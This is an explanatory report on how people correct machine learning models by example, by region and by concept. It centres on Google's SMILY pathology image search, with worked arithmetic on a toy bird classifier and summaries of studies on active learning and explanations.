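# Correcting a learned model by example, by region and by concept: interactive machine learning with human feedback

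## What it means to correct a model interactively

Interactive machine learning means building or adjusting a model in short cycles. In each cycle, a person looks at what the model does, corrects it, sees the effect, and decides whether to correct it again. The person does not need to know how to program. A doctor can see that a search has returned the wrong kind of tissue, and a musician can hear that a gesture-controlled instrument has made the wrong sound. Either may know something the model's builders do not, and the cycle lets them use that knowledge to change the model. A correction is any feedback a person gives to change what a model does, such as a label on a whole photograph, an outline around part of it, or a request for more of some quality.

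### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a birdwatcher has a collection of photographs and two tools. A classifier takes a photograph and outputs "gull" or "not gull". An image search takes a photograph and returns the most similar ones in the collection. Both run on a neural network, which takes in the photograph as pixel values and multiplies and adds them in layer after layer to produce an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and changing them changes the answers.

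Late in the calculation, the network reduces the photograph to a fairly short list of numbers, called its embedding. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each photograph a point in space, with similar photographs close together. The image search then only has to find the points nearest to the query. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, used embeddings of 128 numbers in an image search for pathologists.

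Which items an embedding treats as similar depends on the task it was trained for. In an example from Google's course page *Embeddings*, cereal and breakfast sausage are probably close together in a model that suggests dishes by time of day and far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest. Likewise, a birdwatcher searching for birds in the same posture may get birds against the same sky, even though the search measured every distance correctly.

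The classifier adds one more step. Pretend that the embedding has just two numbers: *water*, which is 1 if there is water in the background and 0 if not, and *white*, which is 1 for white plumage. (Real embeddings rarely have such readable entries.) The classifier computes

score = 2 × water + 0.5 × white − 1

and turns the score into a probability of "gull", p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Above one half, it outputs "gull". With these weights every bird over water comes out as a gull and every bird on land does not, whatever its colour. Water is a spurious feature here: it predicted the right answer in the training photographs, where most gulls were at sea, but it has no lasting connection with being a gull.

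Weights like these come out of training. A loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right label, and training searches for the weights that make the total loss smallest. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write the search as

θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum of L(x, y; θ) over all (x, y) in D

where θ stands for the weights, D for the training set, x for an input, y for its label and L for the loss. The usual tool is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and steepness in which the loss rises. Google's *Linear regression* sets out the procedure: compute the loss, find the direction that lowers it, move the weights a small way in that direction, and repeat until the loss stops falling. Retraining means running this again after something has changed, either from scratch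 or from the current weights.

### Show, correct, update, show again

*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) describes interactive machine learning as a tight "set-and-check" loop. The person gives the system information, the system updates the model, and the person compares the change with what they wanted.

In the bird collection, the classifier might give a gull on a rooftop a probability of only 0.38 of being a gull, and the birdwatcher labels it "gull". The gradient step for this classifier adds the gap between the right answer (1) and the probability (0.38) to the constant and to the weight of every feature present. A real system would take a far smaller step, but this one keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand. The birdwatcher then notices that the classifier has called a dark duck on a pond a gull, corrects that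 too, and the loop continues.

| Correction | Water weight | White weight | Constant | p(gull), rooftop gull | p(gull), duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1. Rooftop bird is a gull | 2.00 | 1.12 | −0.38 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 2. Duck is not a gull | 1.16 | 1.12 | −1.21 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 3. Rooftop bird is a gull | 1.16 | 1.64 | −0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 4. Duck is not a gull | 0.55 | 1.64 | −1.31 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

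The first correction fixes the rooftop gull and makes the duck worse. The second barely fixes the duck and undoes the first. Both are right only after the fourth. Every label was correct, but the two photographs share a constant, so a change made for one also affects the other. A birdwatcher who looked only at the photograph just corrected would have missed this, so the last step of the cycle, showing the model's behaviour again, has to cover more than the corrected item. This step is also neglected. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of people who guide software agents by feedback, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved anything than to how agents learn from it.

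Interactive machine learning differs from the way engineers usually build models in how the model is updated. In *Power to the People* (2014), Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe the updates as rapid, focused and incremental. They come immediately after the user's input, change one aspect of the model, and never change it drastically in a single step. The duck example shows that updates are not always this focused. In a talk titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Dan Olsen says that on many problems a user can annotate data, train a classifier and see the result within four or five seconds. In course slides of the same title, Knox adds that the person must intend to teach, which excludes a website that adapts to someone's clicks without their knowledge.

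In ordinary development, users influence the model only through engineers. Amershi and colleagues describe a team that grouped protein structures for biochemists. The engineers produced a grouping and called a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The engineers then adjusted the settings before the next meeting. The team found this so laborious that it later wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

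Much of the feedback that people give to current AI models still reaches the models slowly, through developers, and the people who gave it take no part in the update. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how an interface turns users' selections, rankings and ratings into training data, which AI developers then use to update the model. They may fine-tune the model on good answers, train it towards a reward based on human feedback, or train it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

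### Where a correction lands

The same complaint, that the classifier pays too much attention to water, can enter the system at several points.

| Where it lands | In the bird collection | Effect on the next photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Query or prompt | The birdwatcher crops the water out and searches again | None |
| Concept layer | The birdwatcher changes the model's estimate of "webbed feet" from 0.2 to 1 | None, unless the system saves the change |
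| Training set | The birdwatcher adds rooftop gulls and pond ducks, with labels | Yes, after retraining |
| Loss | An engineer adds a penalty for relying on water | Yes, after retraining |
| Weights | Someone sets the water weight to zero by hand | Yes, at once |

Only some models have a concept layer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have words for, such as webbed feet or a hooked bill, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A person can therefore overwrite a wrong prediction and see how the answer changes.

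For the last three rows, Chen and colleagues show how one request can take different technical forms. Suppose a public official asks that a project proposal's chance of funding rise with the population concerned. An engineer can add or remove data points until the training set shows that pattern. The engineer can also keep the data and replace the loss L with L + λR, where R is a penalty for breaking the rule and λ sets how much the penalty counts, or search only among weights that make the model follow the rule. Someone other than the official chooses among these methods.

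Editing weights directly suits simple models, whose individual weights people can interpret. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words count towards "work" or "personal" and lets the user raise or lower their weights. A user could not do this with the millions of weights in an image network.

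A temporary correction changes the current query or prompt but not the model's weights. For example, if a user types "make it shorter" to a chatbot, the instruction doesn't carry over to the next conversation. A lasting correction changes the training data, the training objective or the weights, and so affects later cases. A birdwatcher who crops the water out of a photo today must do it again tomorrow. Retraining the model removes that need but may make the model worse at recognizing ducks.

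Some systems do not fit these definitions neatly. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems that outline objects in images, including two such cases. BIFSeg adjusts a network's weights in response to a user's scribbles, but only for the current image, so later images do not benefit. MultiverSeg leaves its weights unchanged but uses finished images and their outlines as context for the next image. To tell whether a correction will last, one therefore has to check how it affects the next case, not just whether the weights changed.

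### Two things called a mental model

In psychology, a mental model is the knowledge people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) distinguishes a team member's mental model of the task from their mental model of the team. Interactive machine learning needs a similar distinction. The birdwatcher has a mental model of the task, which includes an idea of what a gull is, and the classifier ought to match it. The birdwatcher also has a mental model of the classifier, which ought to accurately reflect what the classifier will output and why.

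Corrections can improve a model while making the user's understanding of it less accurate. Suppose a birdwatcher has ten photographs, of which four show white gulls at sea, one the gull on the roof, two dark ducks on water, two crows on land and one a white dove on land. Before any correction, the classifier relies on water alone and gets seven right. The birdwatcher has noticed this ("it just looks for water") and can predict its output on all ten. After the four corrections in the table above, the classifier gets nine right. But if the birdwatcher still believes it just looks for water, their predictions are now wrong for both ducks, the rooftop gull and the dove, and right for only six photographs. Undoing the corrections would return the classifier to seven right and make the birdwatcher's predictions correct for all ten again.

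The dove is the only photograph the classifier still gets wrong. More labels would not help, because the dove has the same two numbers as the rooftop gull and no setting of the weights can separate them. Dudley and Kristensson say that one of the field's main difficulties is that users assign labels based on features they can see but the system cannot represent. A birdwatcher who understood the classifier well would stop labelling doves and ask for a different embedding.

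That is the practical reason to care about the second kind of mental model. Teso and colleagues argue that uninformed feedback wastes effort and can harm the model, and that watching a model's behaviour change is a poor way to learn what feedback to give next. *Tell me more?*, a 2012 study of a music recommender, offers some experimental support. The participants whose understanding of the system improved most were significantly more likely to get it working to their satisfaction. This is a correlation, and the keener participants may simply have done better at both.

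### From relevance feedback to three kinds of correction

The oldest form of the cycle comes from text search. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, date it to the mid-1960s. The user runs a rough first search and marks which results are relevant, and the system rewrites the query. Stanford NLP Group's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* gives the classic rule:

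new query = α × old query + β × (average of relevant items) − γ × (average of non-relevant items)

Queries and documents are both lists of term weights, so the rule moves the query towards the documents the user liked and away from those they did not. Typical settings are α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, because positive feedback has proved much more valuable than negative feedback.

Salton and Buckley work through an example with two terms, "retrieval" and "information", in which the old query and the relevant document count equally. The query starts with weights (0.7, 0.3). The user marks a document on information science, (0.2, 0.8), as relevant, which moves the query to (0.45, 0.55). To get a document's match score, they multiply its weight for each term by the query's and add the results. The marked document's score rises from 0.38 to 0.53, while the score of a document on retrieval systems,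 (0.9, 0.1), falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so the marked document now ranks higher.

A document the user marks as relevant ranks higher in the second search because the system built the new query from it. This inflates the results, so before scoring a search, Salton and Buckley removed every document the user had already seen. Relevance feedback is a temporary correction because it changes only the query.

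The field got its name much later. Researchers usually credit Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which proposed that users train a classifier, view its output and correct it, and which presented Crayons, a tool for doing this by painting on images. Ware and colleagues had used the phrase as a title two years earlier, in *Interactive machine learning* (2001), where users construct the classifier themselves. Fails and Olsen added the emphasis on speed, which matters because users correcting a classifier on screen will not wait days for it to train. In a passage that Knox reproduces, they wrote that classical methods could treat training time as unimportant as long as it did not run to too many days.

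By 2014 Amershi and colleagues were arguing that researchers needed to study users as much as algorithms. One of their examples is a 2007 experiment in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier, with explanations of its decisions, and invited them to fix its mistakes however they liked. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, which included proposing different features and asking for some to count for more or less. Users can't express either kind of change just by correcting a label.

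Cai and colleagues found that pathologists wanted the same thing, and the names for three forms of correction come from their search tool. Refine-by-example means correcting a model by pointing to, labelling or comparing whole items. Refine-by-region means marking which part of an item should or should not count. Refine-by-concept means naming a property and saying how present it is or how much it should count. None of these forms is tied to one row of the table of landing places. For example, choosing an example in the pathologists' tool changes the current query but not the network, whereas painting an example in Crayons adds it to the training set and affects how the classifier treats later images.

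## One system with all three tools: image search for pathologists

The names of the three forms of correction come from SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), an image search tool. Researchers at Google built it for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, often to diagnose cancer, and described it in two papers in 2019. A pathologist who is unsure about a sample selects part of the digitized slide, and SMILY returns the most similar images from past patients with their diagnoses.

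SMILY uses a network trained on everyday pictures, with no tissue images. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) reports a training set of about 500 million pictures of things like dogs, trees and manufactured objects, in 18,000 classes. The network processed three pictures at a time, two from one class and one from another, and training adjusted the weights so that pictures from the same class were closer together in embedding space than pictures from different classes. The weights were then frozen. SMILY cuts every slide into patches of 300 × 300 pixels and stores an embedding of 128 numbers for each one.

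### Similar in which respect?

A network trained on images of things like dogs and trees is fairly good at matching tissue. Hegde and colleagues tested it on prostate patches that pathologists had labelled with a Gleason pattern, which describes how severe the cancer looks. For 73.1% of queries, at least one of the top five results had the same Gleason pattern as the query. Only 25.3% of queries had a top-five result that matched both the Gleason pattern and the type of structure, such as a nerve or an artery. In another test, on three organs, the search found the right type of structure for 65.3% of queries and the right structure from the right organ for 40.0%.

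Two patches may share an organ, a stain, a structure or a grade, and the query image alone does not show which of these the pathologist cares about. Hegde and colleagues concluded that a search with no information about the user's purpose should return a variety of results.

Cai and colleagues wanted to give the search that information. They met three pathologists roughly every other week for several months, at first using paper cut-outs instead of software. A pathologist grading prostate cancer starts with a hypothesis, say Gleason 3, and a list of alternatives to rule out. The choice is often hard, and the patient's treatment, from surgery to watching and waiting, usually depends on it. The pathologists therefore wanted to see similar images from other diagnoses as well as the one they suspected, in case they had missed something. They also wanted to point at a particular gland and have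 the search match it. One described caring about inflammation at one moment and wanting the search to ignore it the next.

A better network would not make the tools redundant, because the same person may want two different kinds of similarity for the same slide within a few minutes, and no fixed measure of distance can be right both times. The pathologists also described some features that could not be outlined, such as tissue that looked "silky" or formed "sheets", because these are properties of the whole image.

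### Three ways to move the query

All three tools replace the 128 numbers of the query with 128 different ones and run the search again.

With refine-by-region, the user crops the image and the crop becomes the new query. SMILY compares it only with stored crops of a similar size, since the database also holds smaller crops of each patch. The network accepts only certain proportions, so if the user draws a long thin box, SMILY finds the nearest acceptable box. It outlines that box in red because the pathologists had asked to know which part of the image the network would receive.

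With refine-by-example, the user pins some of the search results, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches from the average. In Rocchio's rule, this means setting the weights on the old query and on non-relevant items to zero, so the original image no longer affects the search. Cai and colleagues chose this because users in early tests found the results easier to interpret when they stayed close to the chosen examples. In *InstructSee*, a later system, the first query keeps some influence. Users mark retrieved images as positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions from a language model, which then rewrites the query. Each image's new score is a weighted average of its match with the rewritten query and its previous score.

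Refine-by-concept was the new technique. The user moves a slider marked, for example, "Fused Glands", and SMILY adds a multiple of a concept activation vector to the query:

new query = old query + slider setting × concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept vectors to measure how much a concept affects a classifier's output. SMILY uses them to change what a search returns. To make the sliders, two pathologists labelled whether each concept was present in each of 100 images. For each concept, a linear classifier was then fitted to find the flat boundary that best separates the embeddings of images with the concept from a random selection of those without it. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary.

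A made-up embedding with two dimensions is enough to show the steps. Its first number is the amount of stroma (the supporting tissue around the glands), and its second is how fused the glands are. Two labelled images with fused glands lie at (0.8, 0.8) and (1.2, 0.8), and two without lie at (0.8, 0) and (1.2, 0). The best boundary is a horizontal line at height 0.4, and the direction at right angles to it is (0, 1). The query is at (1, 0), and the archive has two images, A at (0.9, 0.1) and B at (1.1, 0.6). Moving the slider to +0.5 takes the query to (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5).

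| Slider | Query | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.61 | A |
| +0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.14 | B |

The nearest neighbour changes from A to B, which has more gland fusion than the query and nearly the same amount of stroma. The switch happens at +0.35, where A and B are equally far away. Below that, moving the slider doesn't change the top result.

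Labels from pathologists are expensive, so Cai and colleagues tested how few they needed. Vectors learned from 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with vectors learned from all the images for that concept. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees. That is close in 128 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles. But it only shows that 20 labels produce much the same vector as the full set. If most of the images with fused glands also happened to have darker staining, both vectors would point partly towards dark staining and still be similar to each other. Kim and colleagues had warned that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector. To guard against this, they retrained each concept's vector, typically 500 times against different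 random images, and rejected concepts that gave inconsistent results.

The network stays frozen, so every correction in SMILY is temporary, and the next pathologist to submit the same image gets the same first page of results. The sliders persist because someone labelled images and saved the vectors, but they have no effect until a user moves one. SMILY is therefore evidence about steering a model, not about whether a model can learn from the same kinds of correction. The report later covers methods that retrain the model.

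### Did the results move the right way?

Cai and colleagues first tested the tools by having two pathologists rate, on a 7-point scale, how strongly a given feature was present in search results from before and after refinement. The pathologists didn't know which results were refined and weren't asked for a diagnosis.

| Tool | Rating before | Rating after | Cases with more of the feature after |
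|---|---|---|---|
| Refine-by-region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Refine-by-example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Refine-by-concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

The region test used ten images in which the important gland filled only about a quarter of the picture. The other two tests used 40 query images, ten for each of four concepts: amount of stroma, overstaining with the dye eosin, fused glands and tubular glands. Refine-by-example made the results worse in 7% of cases, either because the first page of results had no good examples or because the chosen examples mixed several features.

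The concept slider did better in this comparison, but the test somewhat favored it. To refine by example, a pathologist had to find suitable images among the results. In the slider test, the researchers already knew the concept and shifted the query along its vector, so nobody could pick the wrong slider. The ratings also covered only the feature in question, so a page of images with fused glands would have scored well even if they had nothing else in common with the patient's tissue.

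As a further check, a third pathologist tried to name each concept from the slider results alone. For most concepts, the pathologist guessed correctly and named nothing else. For Fused Glands, the pathologist also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue.

### Twelve pathologists, six difficult images

The main study compared SMILY with a conventional search that listed the most similar images in order. Twelve pathologists, with 1 to 20 years of experience after training, each examined six prostate images, three with each system. Cai and colleagues picked images that had already received conflicting diagnoses. Some were on the border between two grades, some had a large irrelevant feature next to a small relevant one, and some contained a mixture of patterns.

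On 7-point scales, participants rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis than those they found with the conventional search (4.7 against 3.7). They said the work took less effort with SMILY (2.8 against 3.3) but was no less frustrating. The study measured trust through ratings of capability, where SMILY scored 6.0 against 4.7, and benevolence, where it scored 5.8 against 2.6. All twelve participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". With SMILY they refined the search instead of paging through results, so they clicked through an average of 0.4 further pages, against 2.6 with the conventional search.

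These ratings are for SMILY as a whole. Besides the three correction tools, it had a filter for diagnoses, a button for showing more variety within a diagnosis, and a scatterplot of the results. The conventional system had none of the refinement tools, so it's hard to say how much of the preference came from the three correction tools.

The tools differ more clearly in the activity logs. One round of refine-by-example took a median of 86 seconds, compared with 15 for refine-by-concept. Users of refine-by-example spent time looking for good images, pinned about two per round, and then often could not tell whether the new page was better. Users tended to keep adjusting a slider once they had started, so the median lengths of an unbroken run were closer, at 139 seconds for refine-by-example and 91 for refine-by-concept.

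Pathologists also used the tools for different jobs. Many began with a crop to isolate one area and then made finer adjustments with examples or sliders. Pinning an example took little thought, because they could recognize a good match before they could say why it matched. To use a slider, they had to name the feature. Gland fusion helps to separate Gleason 3 from Gleason 4, so some moved the Fused Glands slider through its range and looked at the diagnoses along the way to judge where their own case belonged. One participant kept getting too much stroma from pinned examples, because every image worth pinning also had a lot of it, and fixed this with a slider.

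Cai and colleagues found that the tools had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or on the pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7), but the study was too small to rule one out. Twelve people diagnosed three images each with each system, which gives 36 diagnoses per system. If each diagnosis is scored as right or wrong, a study of that size would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 30 percentage points or more. Experts had also disagreed about these images beforehand, so the "right" answers are less certain. Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial.

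### Correcting the search to find out how it works

Besides refining their results, the participants used the tools to test why the system had returned a strange image. They looked for something in the query that might explain it, then changed the query to see if they were right. One suspected that a second gland was responsible and wanted to cut it out and search again. Such a test is a small controlled experiment, and it needs no explanation from the system. Some users went on to crop out troublesome areas before their first search.

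Pathologists needed such experiments because, when a result is strange, the search may have matched something irrelevant or the pathologist may have overlooked something. One participant kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia and began to doubt their reading of the slide. Removing the suspected cause and repeating the search helps to tell which happened. If removing a patch of irrelevant tissue makes the odd results disappear, the search had probably matched that tissue.

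The evidence consists of remarks and observed behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the pathologists reached the right conclusion. At least one participant was far off, suspecting that the system was trying to mimic the human brain. It's also easy to give the search too much credit. The network had been trained to tell everyday objects apart and had never been taught what any disease looks like. A page of unexpected diagnoses means that this network rated the patches as similar, which gives the pathologist a reason to look again but doesn't count as a second opinion.

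### Where the tools failed

"Impure" examples cause trouble because SMILY averages them. Suppose the user wants more gland fusion and pins results at (1.5, 0.7) and (1.3, 0.5) in the two-dimensional space above. Their average is (1.4, 0.6), which has more fusion but also 40% more stroma than the original query. SMILY cannot determine which property the user wanted. If two examples have little in common, their average may resemble neither.

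*Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem in a search where the query is a region of a slide. The system splits the region into patches and averages their embeddings only if the patches are alike, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Otherwise it groups similar patches and sends each group's average as a separate query. A past case then ranks highly if it contains good matches for all the queries. This avoids averaging different kinds of tissue together, but it doesn't reveal which kind the pathologist cares about.

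Sliders have a related weakness. With Fused Glands at its maximum, SMILY sometimes returned benign stroma, which contains small dots that look like extremely fused glands. Suppose the labelled images with fused glands also had more stroma, so the classifier learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A setting of +0.5 then moves the query to (1.3, 0.4), and an image at (1.4, 0.3), with a lot of stroma and only modest fusion, ranks above image B. The unwanted shift grows with the slider setting, so it distorts the results most at the extremes.

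This problem now has a name, entanglement. As *Explaining Explainability* (2024) puts it, when two concepts are entangled, a measurement of the model's sensitivity to one unknowingly includes the effect of the other. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions when the training photographs show both on the same men. They learn all the vectors together and add a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles:

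total loss = loss for fitting the concepts + α × penalty for overlap

If α is too large, the vectors become perfectly separate but no longer represent their concepts. With a suitable α, they were almost exactly at right angles and still distinguished images with a concept from those without it nearly as well as before. Those experiments used celebrity faces and computer-generated birds. Tissue may be harder because some features occur together for biological reasons, and a search can only return images that exist. Following a direction that represents only fused glands might lead to a region where the archive has no images.

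The negative end of a slider also surprised users, who asked for less gland fusion expecting separate glands and sometimes got tissue with no glands at all. This followed from the classifier's training. It had learned to separate fused glands from random other images, and an image without glands is on the far side of that boundary. Cai and colleagues retrained the vectors with examples of the opposite concept as the negatives, a variant that Kim and colleagues had proposed for comparing related concepts. A slider's designer has to decide whether "less" should mean the absence of a thing or its opposite.

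Confirmation bias is the most worrying risk, because the tools can cause it even when they work perfectly. Participants said they felt reassured when each refinement returned more cases of the diagnosis they already suspected. Suppose a pathologist suspects Gleason 4 and sees it in 5 of the first 15 results. They raise the Fused Glands slider, and now it appears in 12. Gland fusion is a sign of Gleason 4, so the number would tend to rise whatever the patient's tissue looked like, and the increase is not evidence about the patient. One participant noticed this and worried about getting back their own subjective interpretation. Cai and colleagues saw no sign of worse decisions, but their study was too small to rule them out. They suggest that a system could point out refinements the user has not tried, or alert the user when a change strengthens the case for another diagnosis.

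### Image search since SMILY

Researchers soon applied concept vectors to other kinds of search. Kim and Lentz (2022), in *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors*, worked with artists and photographers on finding images by subjective qualities such as mood. Göpfert (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, used the vectors to improve recommendations and accounted for users meaning different things by the same word. For music, *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) describes a system that converts the query's embedding into a set of features, raises or lowers those linked to a concept, and converts the result back into an embedding. The features cannot go below zero, which limits how far the system can reduce a concept.

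In pathology, the networks used for image search have changed more than the way pathologists correct the results. Roesel and colleagues tested four networks, the best of which was trained on 5.5 million tissue slides. Their system still keeps the network frozen and lets the pathologist mark a region. On 137 salivary gland tumours, the best network's top result had the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a pathologist chose the region and 53.5% when software did, with rare and common diagnoses weighted equally. The other three networks also did better with the pathologist's choice. The comparison is loose because the automatic figures combine two sizes of region, but it suggests that marking the right region still helps a network trained on tissue.

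Users can also now type a concept instead of waiting for someone to build a slider. The simplest method is to embed the image and the words separately and add the two vectors, much as SMILY adds a concept vector. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval*, found that this often returns the image the user started with. In their test of finding one image from another plus a phrase, the best system that used addition ranked the right answer first 47.9% of the time. A language model that processes the picture and the words together did so 54.1% of the time. The gap was much wider when the query was several images and the target was their caption, with 44.3% for addition and 79.8% for the language model. The systems differ in other ways too, so addition may not explain the whole gap.

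Two other studies give better evidence that image search can improve diagnosis. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* reports that doctors reading MRI scans were right 55.88% of the time with their usual reference tools, 70.59% with image search alone and 83.33% with both, though the last figure is based on only 30 diagnoses. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), four pathologists assessed 50 slides unaided and then, a month later, with the five most similar past slides beside each one. Their average accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.81 at grading liver cancer and from 0.85 to 0.91 at detecting the spread of breast cancer. The unaided session always came first, so some of the gain may come from practice. All four became more confident on both tasks,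 including one whose accuracy at detecting spread fell from 0.92 to 0.88. Neither study measured what being able to correct the search would add.

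## Showing users what the model does before they correct it

A pathologist using SMILY sees the effect of each correction as a new page of images. A classifier gives its user less information, often only a label and a probability. The birdwatcher can't object to the classifier's reliance on water until there is some sign of it on the screen, which depends on which photographs the system shows and what it shows about each one.

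### Which cases to show

Some systems let users choose which items to check. With EluciDebug, an email sorter with adjustable word weights, people look through their mail and correct whatever seems wrong. They find the mistakes they care about, but only among the emails they happen to open.

In active learning, the system chooses the cases and asks the user to label them. The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case the model is least sure of. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, used a version based on entropy. If the model gives class k a probability of p_k, the entropy is

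H = −(sum over all classes k of p_k × log₂ p_k)

and the system asks about the unlabelled item with the highest H. With two classes, H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each class a probability of one half. Two variants pick the item whose most likely class has the lowest probability, or the item with the smallest gap between its two most likely classes. With two classes, all three rules make the same choice. With three they can differ: probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have the smaller gap, but 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 have the higher entropy.

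For the ten bird photographs, before any correction, the rule gives this order:

| Photograph | p(gull) | Entropy | Classifier right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on the roof | 0.38 | 0.96 | No |
| White dove on land | 0.38 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Two dark ducks on water | 0.73 | 0.84 | No |
| Two crows on land | 0.27 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Four white gulls at sea | 0.82 | 0.69 | Yes |

The ducks, which the classifier gets wrong, have the same entropy as the crows, which it gets right, because entropy measures the model's uncertainty rather than its errors. A swan on a lake is white and over water, like the gulls at sea, so the classifier would call it a gull with a probability of 0.82, and the system would select it for labelling last. A birdwatcher who labelled only the photographs the system selected might work for a long time before finding a mistake the classifier made with high confidence. Adding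 some randomly chosen photographs is a simple precaution.

### What to show about each case

For the duck on the pond, the birdwatcher could see any of the following.

| Display | What it might show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Gull" | Why |
| Confidence | 0.73 | Why, and whether such confidence is deserved |
| Feature contributions | Water +2, white 0, starting value −1 | Anything the model has no named feature for |
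| Attribution map | The pond lit up | Whether the colour, the ripples or the reflection mattered |
| Influential words (for text) | "Pond" highlighted in a caption | How the words work together |
| Training-data summary | "Most gull photographs include water" | Whether the model uses this |

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Teso and colleagues illustrate its ambiguity with a map that highlights a red sports car. The model may have responded to a car, to a sports car or to something red, and a user who wants to correct it needs to know which.

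In a simple model the contributions are exact, because each is the feature's value times its weight. But an exact explanation of one case can still mislead. For the gull on the roof, the display would show white +0.5, water 0, starting value −1. The photograph contains no water, so nothing in the display suggests that the classifier relies on water. This is also one of the two photographs that uncertainty sampling would pick first. Teso and colleagues warn more generally that accurate explanations of too few cases can make a model look better than it is.

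### Who benefits from an explanation

Ghai and colleagues tested whether explanations help people label. Their 36 participants, recruited online, used census details to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They first practised on 20 cases and could consult a sheet of income statistics. The system then chose cases by uncertainty sampling and retrained after every answer. Twelve participants saw only the person's details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the details, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a model that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had learned from 200 labels.

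Twenty labels raised the early model's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points in the first group, 11.7 in the second and 11.8 in the third. The differences between groups were not significant. The late model hardly changed in any group. The system learned only from the labels, so the study did not test whether comments on explanations can improve a model. The section on correcting by region covers models that train on corrected explanations.

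The average combines opposite results for stronger and weaker participants. People who had done well in practice labelled better if they saw the explanation than if they saw the prediction alone, while people who had done badly labelled worse. The weaker participants more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the model's reasoning pulls people towards its answer when they don't know enough to find the flaw. With twelve people per group, the difference rests on a handful of participants, but it contradicts the researchers' prediction that explanations would help novices most.

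Explanations helped people judge how much the model had improved. On a 5-point scale, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 and in the late one at 2.99. Showing predictions alone had no such effect. People who saw neither and had no experience with AI were especially inclined to trust whatever model they had trained.

The questions also got harder. As the model learned the easy cases, uncertainty sampling picked borderline ones, and the share of labels that matched the census fell from 62–67% to 54–59%. Guessing would get about half right, so asking for more labels at that stage mostly collects noise.

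### What people say when they see the reasons

The group with explanations could also write comments, and 142 of these were specific enough to classify.

| Kind of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Give a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Remove a feature, reverse its effect or add one | 28 |
| Rank or compare several features | 12 |
| Consider how features combine | 10 |
| Question how the model gets from features to a decision | 6 |
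| Remark on how the explanation has changed | 5 |

People who saw only predictions wrote mostly about the person's job. People who saw the bar chart commented on more features and often objected to ones they found surprising, such as marital status or gender. They typically mentioned one feature at a time and said whether it should count for more or less, but not by how much, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Only one participant proposed adding a feature that the chart did not show. A display therefore shapes the corrections users give, and they are unlikely to mention features it leaves out.

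Participants also rated each explanation, and gave higher ratings when the model's prediction was right. So even a simple rating is some evidence of whether the model has made a mistake.

### Explanations with no way to respond

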